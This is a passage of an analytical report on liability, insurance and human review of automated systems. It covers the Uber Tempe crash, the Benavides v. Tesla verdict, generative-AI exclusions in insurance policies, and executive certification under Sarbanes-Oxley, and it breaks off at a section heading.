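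Estimates of how often patients appeal vary widely. The Minnesota complaint gives a figure of about 0.2 per cent. Rogin, a PBS correspondent, reports the same figure from federal data on 49 million refusals in 2021, but those data appear to cover only individual plans bought on the government's HealthCare.gov marketplace. The inspector general's figure for nursing facilities is much higher, at 18 per cent, perhaps because far more money is at stake and nursing homes help with the paperwork. Even at that rate, most refusals are never reviewed. Van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself, needed two appeals and seven months to get his $350. The test was meant to find out whether he had a vitamin D deficiency, but another Cigna doctor rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency.

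Medicare is now trying automated review in its traditional programme, which has required far fewer advance approvals than the private plans. Its WISeR model began in January 2026 in six states and covers a short list of services, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Technology companies use AI to check whether a requested service meets Medicare's rules, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A refusal that the provider successfully challenges prevents no spending and so should earn the company nothing, but if nobody challenges a wrongful refusal, the company that employs the clinician gets a share of the apparent saving unless Medicare's own checks find the mistake.

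## Drivers and safety operators: blame for automated cars

The doctors who signed Cigna's refusals ran little personal risk, but someone who supervises an automated car can go to prison if she misses its mistake. Her job also differs from theirs because the car acts without her approval, and she may have only a few seconds to stop it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates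 transport accidents. The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally liable.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | She becomes "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
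| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez steers left, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe.

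The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

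Vasquez could probably still have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down to where investigators believed she had put the phone. But her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's staff messages on another, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

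Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Each car carried two people until autumn 2017, when the company removed the second to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers seldom checked the video unless someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed that route 73 times.

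The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone because, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger by looking up. But Uber had disabled one safeguard, limited another and removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road.

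### A settlement for Uber and a conviction for the operator

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court would set a precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). A year later, county attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. She gave no reasons in her letter, but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

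Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash had only been a matter of time with just one employee in the car.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but by the NTSB's figures, Vasquez would have had at least two seconds to respond if she had been watching. It is less clear that a person can keep watching through a whole shift in which almost nothing happens.

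Uber paid compensation, and Vasquez got a criminal record. Having an operator to blame gave Uber little protection from the family's claim, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees. It may have helped the company avoid criminal charges, but Polk gave no reasons in the letter, so nobody can be sure.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's drivers are customers, so the company isn't vicariously liable for their mistakes. Its Autopilot system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides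 Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

McGee admitted that he hadn't been watching the road. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reports that he had already settled with the family, so only Tesla was on trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked features that would have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that McGee was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. They also said that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was.

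In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct. Tesla was therefore liable for nearly three-quarters of the total award, although it had only a third of the fault. McGee's share of the fault still reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million.

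Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say a manufacturer need not warn drivers of an obvious danger such as looking for a phone at 62 mph. They also say the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others, and so discourages manufacturers from adding any. But an association of plaintiffs' lawyers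 told the court that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026).

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would be about $128 million and Tesla's total bill would fall to about $170 million. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reports that Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict on 9 November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal yet.

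The verdict shows that a jury may hold the maker partly responsible even when the driver admits he wasn't looking. But the Eleventh Circuit may overturn it on appeal, and two California juries had already cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. If the court accepts that McGee's recklessness was the sole cause, makers of similar systems will have good reason to keep relying on drivers they have told to pay attention.

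### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied this division of blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cases only one driver made a mistake, such as when the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. In others both did, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to intervene.

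When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that if standards for these cars come from jury verdicts, manufacturers may have too little reason to fix their software. They suggested legislation might be needed instead.

In both the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, a human made mistakes and, at least allegedly, so did a machine or its designers. The jury's split between McGee and Tesla fits the finding but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows how much blame the jury would have given a human co-driver who had failed to stop the car. Jurors also hear days of evidence about a company's decisions, while study participants read only a short story.

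Later findings are mixed. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, found that participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to prevent the crash. This supports Awad's team and suggests that blame depends less on control than it should. But in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human-automation cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human had, and blamed the automation and its creators more. Their experiments compared crashes caused by either the human or the automation, so they don't directly contradict the finding about crashes where both make mistakes, but they make it doubtful that people are generally lenient towards machines. A manufacturer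 can expect the most leniency when a human is also at fault, so it benefits from having a driver who is supposed to be watching.

### Taking the blame away from the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the entity or withdraw the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

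The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, for example, she has committed no offence. She must still be fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

Under the British rules, the car may ask the person behind the wheel to take over, for instance because it is approaching roadworks. It must give them enough time, and their immunity continues during that period. Once the period ends, they have a driver's legal responsibilities again, whether or not they have taken control. The car must also be able to cope if they don't respond, for instance by stopping. In Tempe, Vasquez got an alert a fifth of a second before impact, and a system that relied on such a warning could not meet the British test.

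The immunity covers criminal law. For compensation, an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay people injured while the car is driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but only if the manufacturer would have been liable to the victim under existing law, so recovery still depends partly on proving a defect or carelessness.

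These rules would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car was a prototype that needed a supervisor, and Autopilot also requires the driver to keep watching. In Britain, both would still be legally responsible as drivers. The new regime is also not fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement it in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

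Some manufacturers have offered to take responsibility without waiting for a law like this. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022. The system let the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, later raised to 95 km/h, if she could take over within about ten seconds when asked. However, she could still be at fault if she ignored a request to take over. Under German law, the car's registered keeper also remains strictly liable to victims, and the keeper's insurer normally pays first.

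In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, at least for now, because of weak demand and high costs. The company turned to a more widely usable system that the driver has to supervise. Liability wasn't among the reported reasons, but the change means that customers again have to watch the road and take much of the blame if they don't.

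### What a supervisor is worth once the maker pays

A maker that has to pay for a crash whether or not somebody was supervising the car is in the same position as a firm under strict liability. Employing a supervisor does not reduce what it owes for a crash, so she is worth employing only if she prevents enough harm to cover her wages.

Suppose a taxi company pays a safety operator $25 an hour to sit in an automated car that averages 25 miles per hour. The US road safety regulator put the harm from traffic crashes in 2019, including deaths and injuries, at almost $1.4 trillion, or about 42 cents for every mile driven. A car as safe as the average human driver would cause about $10.50 of harm an hour. Even if the operator prevented every crash, she would cost more than twice what she saved. If the car were ten times as dangerous, it would cause $105 of harm an hour, and she would cover her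 wages by preventing about a quarter of it.

A company testing an immature system has good reason to employ a supervisor and to make sure she is watching. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. But once the software is good enough, a company that pays for all the harm its cars cause will save money by removing the supervisor, and passengers and pedestrians may be no worse off.

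The calculation is different for a carmaker when the customer supervises the car. Tesla paid McGee no wages for his attention, so even a small reduction in damages made it worthwhile to require him to watch. Camera-based monitoring might have kept his eyes on the road, but Tesla would have had to pay for it, and it might have annoyed buyers. As long as the law lets manufacturers choose between accepting liability and selling a car that needs supervision, they can keep using the driver to limit their liability by never claiming that the car can drive itself.

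## Insurers: AI exclusions and terms on human review

A taxi company that has to pay for its cars' crashes will normally insure against them, as will a bank or a hospital that has to pay for its AI's mistakes. Insurance can remove much of a firm's reason to pay for human review. In the European example, substantive review cost 60 euros per decision and cut the expected harm from 200 euros to 100. If an insurer pays for all the harm and charges the same premium either way, the firm saves 60 euros by skipping the review. This is moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking less care when somebody else bears the loss. But if the insurer charges 200 euros without review and 100 with it, the firm saves 40 euros by keeping its reviewer.

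Besides adjusting the price, an insurer can ask about a firm's procedures on the application form, or make a procedure a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the firm skipped it. It can also send auditors, or exclude a risk altogether. Scholars disagree about how well these measures control risky behaviour. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often do this better than governments. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). With AI, insurers' most visible step so far has been to write exclusions.

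### Silent cover and the first exclusions

A liability policy usually covers a broad category of claims, such as those over accidents or professional errors, and then lists exceptions. Until recently few policies mentioned AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Insurers dislike this "silent" cover because they have not charged for the risk. *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, by the American law firm Fenwick, compares it to "silent cyber", when old policies turned out to cover hacking losses. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

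Most US commercial insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published three optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Insurers can add them to commercial general liability (CGL) policies, which cover a business against outsiders' claims for injury, damaged property or wrongs such as defamation. Verisk described the exclusions for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

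| Form | Harm it excludes if generative AI gave rise to it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and invasion of privacy. A shop whose insurer adds only CG 40 48 is not covered if its chatbot libels someone, but is still covered if the chatbot's advice injures someone. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Lawyers could argue over whether that includes a scoring model that outputs only a number.

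The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further. Its "absolute" exclusion bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever used it. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Berkley intended it for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. The broker Lockton gives the same list, but with employment claims in place of professional errors.

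Berkley's clause could apply even if the policyholder uses no AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. Only the criminals used AI, but if shareholders sued a company's directors over such a loss, Berkley could argue that the claim arose from AI.

### How many policies exclude AI

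American insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These records don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, although the headline of Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) treats the smaller figure as a number of policies. An insurer that files three forms in 49 states could create 147 records without adding an exclusion to any policy, but one record could affect thousands of customers once the insurer starts using the form. The count also leaves out "non-admitted" insurers, which sell specialist cover under looser rules, so exclusions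 may be more common than the filings suggest.

*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, gives figures for 1 January to 21 April 2026 from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Regulators approved just over 41 per cent of the AI exclusions and rejected less than 1 per cent. The rest were presumably pending or needed no explicit approval, so regulators approved nearly all those they ruled on. Reasons for rejection included overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI and conflicts with state AI laws. Seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the filings.

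It is much harder to find out how many insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately, and Lockton described AI-specific exclusions as "the exception". But some customers already have them. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a clause from an actual policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports a prediction by George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. Nothing published so far supports a figure that high, and Testudo stands to gain from the exclusions because it sells cover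 to companies that lose theirs.

### When staff have approved the drawing

If a contractor uses AI to help prepare a drawing for a steel beam, the drawing may contain an error that makes the structure fail and injure someone. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an alert from an insurance broker, warns that under CG 40 47 the insurer may refuse to pay "even if project personnel reviewed and approved the drawing". The exclusion applies if the injury arose out of generative AI, and AI may need to be only one of several causes. Having an engineer spend a day checking the drawing would then give the contractor no more cover than having the engineer sign it unread.

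An absolute exclusion like Berkley's can apply even to failures of review. Lathrop GPM, another law firm, says such exclusions extend to claims about poor AI oversight and about failing to detect AI-generated content from third parties. If a solicitor relied on his client's research, as one did in the case heard alongside Forey's, and did not notice that it came from a chatbot, a clause like this could leave him without cover for the resulting claim.

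A policyholder may have trouble arguing that its engineer's careless check, rather than the AI, caused the accident. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Nick Studer, an executive at the broker Marsh, expects it to be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes when it is part of an existing risk. Policyholders may do better by arguing that the exclusion is ambiguous. An article on healthcare in the National Law Review says that courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, and that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is open to that argument. As of July 2026, there was no leading case on how courts would read these clauses.

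An exclusion does not reward review, but it can still give a firm a reason to pay for it, because the firm bears the loss itself. If a day's checking costs $1,000 and prevents $3,000 of expected harm, an uninsured contractor gains $2,000 from it, while a fully insured contractor whose premium stays the same either way loses $1,000. Excluding AI could therefore lead to more careful review than silent cover did. But a small contractor that any serious accident would bankrupt has less reason to review, because it would not bear the full loss, and the injured person may get nothing.

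### The AI medical scribe

Professional liability insurance covers a professional's mistakes, so her involvement may help get a claim covered. The National Law Review article gives the example of an AI scribe, software that writes up a doctor's consultations. The scribe invents a critical detail, the doctor reads the note without noticing the error, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. This is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the doctor's policy should cover it. But if the note goes straight into a prescription order and no doctor sees it, the insurer could argue that the death did not result from a professional's error.

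The answer also depends on the policy's exclusions. The insurer Hamilton Select has a professional liability exclusion with almost the same wording as the one Haynes Boone found. It would probably apply in both versions of the story, since the insured used the scribe whether or not anyone read its notes.

| Policy | Doctor misses the error | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability, silent on AI | Should pay | Uncertain |
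| Professional liability with Hamilton Select's exclusion | Probably won't pay | Probably won't pay |
| General liability | Unlikely to pay, because it excludes professional services | Unlikely to pay, especially with an AI exclusion |
| Cyber | Usually won't pay, because there was no security breach | Usually won't pay |
| The AI vendor's own professional liability | May pay, but the contract may cap the amount | May pay, but the contract may cap the amount |

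Only the first row gives the hospital an insurance reason to keep the doctor involved. If such an error leads to a $1 million claim once in 200,000 notes, the expected cost is $5 a note. The insurer pays this when a doctor is involved in the decision. If the insurer could successfully refuse half of these claims when no doctor is involved, the hospital would bear $2.50 a note, enough to pay for one minute of the doctor's time at $150 an hour.

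The hospital gets this benefit even if the doctor never catches an error. Malpractice insurance is meant to cover carelessness, so it would probably cover a doctor who signed the note without reading it. Her signature would then have something much like shield value, but it would also help the victim's family, who could collect from the insurer.

### What insurers ask about review

Insurers have started to ask about AI. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette that they "couldn't believe the number of questions" about it on the year's renewal form. The questions covered policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with AI. In *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form*, Molyneux describes similar questions for firms that handle property sales. Neither account shows that an insurer required anyone to check the AI's output.

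Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* describes insurance terms that make AI governance a condition of cover. Under such terms, a firm with poor controls could lose its cover, when previously it might only have paid a higher premium. But "governance" could mean anything from having a written policy to having a person check each output.

Most of the explicit statements about human review come from brokers and law firms. Alera Group, a broker, tells clients they will be more attractive to insurers if they make review of AI outputs mandatory. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, recommends human oversight and approval. Wallens and Gibby (2025) offer insurers a list of questions in *Questions insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. None of this advice obliges an insurer to lower a premium or pay a claim. Published policies that require a person to check AI output are hard to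 find, but such terms may be more common than they appear because insurers keep many of their wordings and forms private.

Even a general question about oversight can affect whether an insurer pays a claim. Arch Insurance's *Professional Indemnity Insurance for Engineers* (2025), a British application form, does not mention AI, but it asks applicants to describe their risk controls, including "internal or external reviews or oversight". A firm might answer that a qualified engineer checks every calculation, when she checks only one in ten of those the AI produces. Arch warns that it may cancel the policy or refuse all or part of a claim if an applicant does not present the risk fairly. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, if the wrong answer was careless, and Arch charged £10,000 but would have charged £20,000 had it known the truth, it could pay only half the claim. If the firm lied deliberately,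 Arch could refuse to pay anything.

This gives the firm a financial reason to do the checks it says it does. But an insurer that doesn't audit will probably look into whether the firm did them only after a large claim, and it will then find it as hard as a court does to tell a careful approval from one given without reading the work. Insurers of English solicitors have even less power. The SRA's minimum terms limit what a policy may exclude and prevent the insurer from cancelling it over a wrong answer, so an insurer worried about AI mostly has to raise the price or refuse to cover the firm.

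Insurers may still develop terms that reward human review. Insuraviews expects some to write exclusions with exceptions for AI use that the policyholder discloses and an auditor can check. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, discuss a report suggesting that premiums may come to reflect the quality of a firm's governance. Either change would reward substantive review only if the insurer checked more than whether somebody had signed.

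### Insuring the AI itself

Affirmative AI cover, which is insurance that expressly covers losses caused by AI, could make a human signature less necessary. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold it since 2018. It examines data on a model's performance before agreeing terms, and pays if the model falls short of an agreed level. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, also assesses a model before covering it. In 2025 it gave the *Financial Times* the example of a chatbot whose answers were correct 95 per cent of the time when cover began and later only 85 per cent. Under such a policy, the insured company would still bear the losses from the original 5 per cent of errors, so it might still be worth paying a reviewer to catch them.

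AIUC, a newer start-up, combines insurance with certification. It has published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, under which testers try to make the agent fail before it receives a certificate.

Before its launch, Testudo said it would not carry out invasive, time-consuming audits. Its insurance would cover injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and financial loss to third parties from generative AI output. Testudo planned to refuse cover to companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, including those that customise somebody else's model. Big "I" lists no requirement for human approval among Testudo's terms.

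Such cover is still in limited supply. According to Ropes & Gray, insurers at Lloyd's often decline risks from large language models because the risks are too unpredictable to price. In an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, describes the specialist policies as narrow, with limits that can be low for the size of the risk.

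Kenneally also examined 357 reported AI incidents and judged that in 329 of them, no standard cyber-security control would have helped. Insurers have a reason to ask for a competent reviewer, who might be able to show that an authorised AI system's decision is right, which a strong login system can't do. But Kenneally assessed only cyber-security controls, so her figures don't show how many of the incidents a reviewer would have prevented.

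Insurance can replace a human reviewer who is kept mainly so that someone will pay for mistakes. Suppose a firm's AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and reviewing each one costs $5, or $500,000 in total. If an insurer charges $200,000 a year without review and $100,000 with it, the firm saves $400,000 a year by dismissing its reviewers. But insurance does not give an AI a licence, so Doctronic needed Utah's permission despite its reported malpractice cover.

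### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make other customers' losses more likely. Many firms now rely on the same few AI models, and one faulty update to a model could harm all its users in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central. Insurers worry more about a single failure that leads to thousands of claims at once. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter Insurance Intel, argues that such AI losses behave like a catastrophe, which general liability insurance is not built to handle.

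Premiums can be much higher when customers' claims are correlated. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, pays an average of $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of $30 million above the average is usually enough. If all the customers use one model that has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

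Investors who put up that reserve want a return. At 8 per cent a year, the $30 million reserve for independent claims costs $2.4 million, or $240 per customer, while the $10 billion reserve for correlated claims costs $800 million, or $80,000 per customer. Adding the $10,000 average loss would bring the premium to about $10,240 with independent claims and about $90,000 with correlated ones. Few customers would pay $90,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but insurers don't know where. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said in October 2026 that there had been few AI claims so far and that the industry needed to better understand how the risks add up.

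Insurers can protect themselves with low limits and aggregation clauses, which treat claims with a common cause as one claim. If an update to an AI scribe introduced the same error into the notes of 300 patients at a hospital with a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total, or less than $17,000 per patient, and the hospital would owe the rest. But such a clause limits only what the insurer owes each customer, and thousands of customers could still claim at once.

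Human reviewers could reduce this problem if they did not all miss the same errors. In the example, if they prevented half the losses even when the model failed everywhere, the premium would fall from about $90,000 to $45,000. Of that saving, $5,000 would come from the lower average loss and $40,000 from the smaller reserve, so review could be worth far more to an insurer than the average harm it prevents. But automation bias might make reviewers everywhere accept the same convincing mistake. Before offering this discount, an insurer would need evidence that reviewers still catch errors when a model that has worked well for months suddenly fails.

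## Named executives: Sarbanes-Oxley certification and the UK Senior Managers Regime

A firm can insure itself against most claims for damages, but it can't take over every penalty that falls on its executives. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bars the firms it regulates from paying an employee's fine or insuring her against one, and a prison sentence can't be transferred to anyone else. Two regimes rely on such personal penalties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes the heads of listed companies certify their accounts. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answer for parts of a bank or other financial firm. Both apply to executives who rank far above the loan officer and may never see an individual decision.

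### What the chief executive certifies

Three sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act deal with what executives say about their accounts and the controls behind them.

| Section | What it requires | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | The chief executive and finance chief certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood and presents the finances fairly, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them | Civil action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
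| 404 | Management reports each year on whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies an outside auditor must give its own opinion | Civil action by the SEC |
| 906 | The same two officers certify that the report complies with securities law and presents the finances fairly | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison for certifying a report they know to be false, or $5 million and 20 years if they do so wilfully |

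A chief executive who signs a false report in good faith commits no crime under section 906, even if she read it carelessly. The lawyer who signed the filings in *Mata* faced a stricter standard, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry. American courts generally treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so an executive can still be liable if she deliberately avoided the truth, but prosecutors have to prove that she suspected something was wrong.

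Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, in a shareholders' lawsuit with a lower standard of proof, a judge found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

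In 2017 a jury convicted Brian Block, former finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, of fraud and of falsely certifying its reports, and he received 18 months in prison. There seems to be no official count of prosecutions under section 906, but known cases are few. The US Justice Department's corporate fraud task force reported convicting more than 200 chief executives and presidents in the five years after it was set up in 2002, mostly under older fraud laws. Those laws already covered executives who knowingly lied to investors, so the certificate often adds little to a prosecutor's case.

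Section 304 is stricter. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling company shares in the 12 months after the company first published the incorrect accounts. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that this applies even if somebody else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Section 304 therefore gives executives a financial reason to find out whether anything is wrong with the accounts, whereas section 906 only gives them a reason not to sign what they know to be false.

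### When AI prepares the accounts

The chief executive of a company with 60 subsidiaries can't check their books herself. Many companies therefore use sub-certifications, which the Act doesn't require. The finance head of each subsidiary signs a statement that her figures are right and that she has reported every control failure she knows of. She may ask her own accountants to sign something similar. Section 906 doesn't apply to these people, but an SEC rule forbids anyone to falsify a company's books, and an employee can be fired for a false statement.

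Suppose one subsidiary replaces ten accountants with an AI system that posts 200,000 entries a quarter. The finance head still signs her certificate, and the certificates signed by people above her look the same as before. But the subsidiary has lost ten people who might have refused to sign, or mentioned that a manager wanted next quarter's sales booked early. The fraud at HealthSouth came to light after Weston Smith, one of the company's finance chiefs, went to the authorities in 2003. He had knowingly signed a false certificate. An AI system may flag a suspicious entry if someone has set it up to do so, but the manager who wants the sales booked early may also control its settings.

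AI could also make the certificates more reliable. If a company requires two approvals for every payment over $10,000, an internal auditor might check 40 payments for both approvals, while software could check all of them. The American auditing standard AS 2201 treats fully automated controls as generally less prone to human lapses. If the auditor can establish that a program has not changed, she may not need to repeat all of last year's tests. It would be hard to skip those tests for an AI model that its vendor updates every month. And if the same model posts the entries and tests the controls, it could miss its own mistakes.

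Sarbanes-Oxley certificates cover the company's accounts, so they offer little protection to the people its decisions affect. Accountants often start from 5 per cent of pre-tax profit when they judge whether an error is material, which is $100 million for a bank with a pre-tax profit of $2 billion. The bank's lending system could wrongly refuse loans to 10,000 bakers, costing them $60 million in total, without making the bank's accounts materially inaccurate.

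### Did certification improve reporting?

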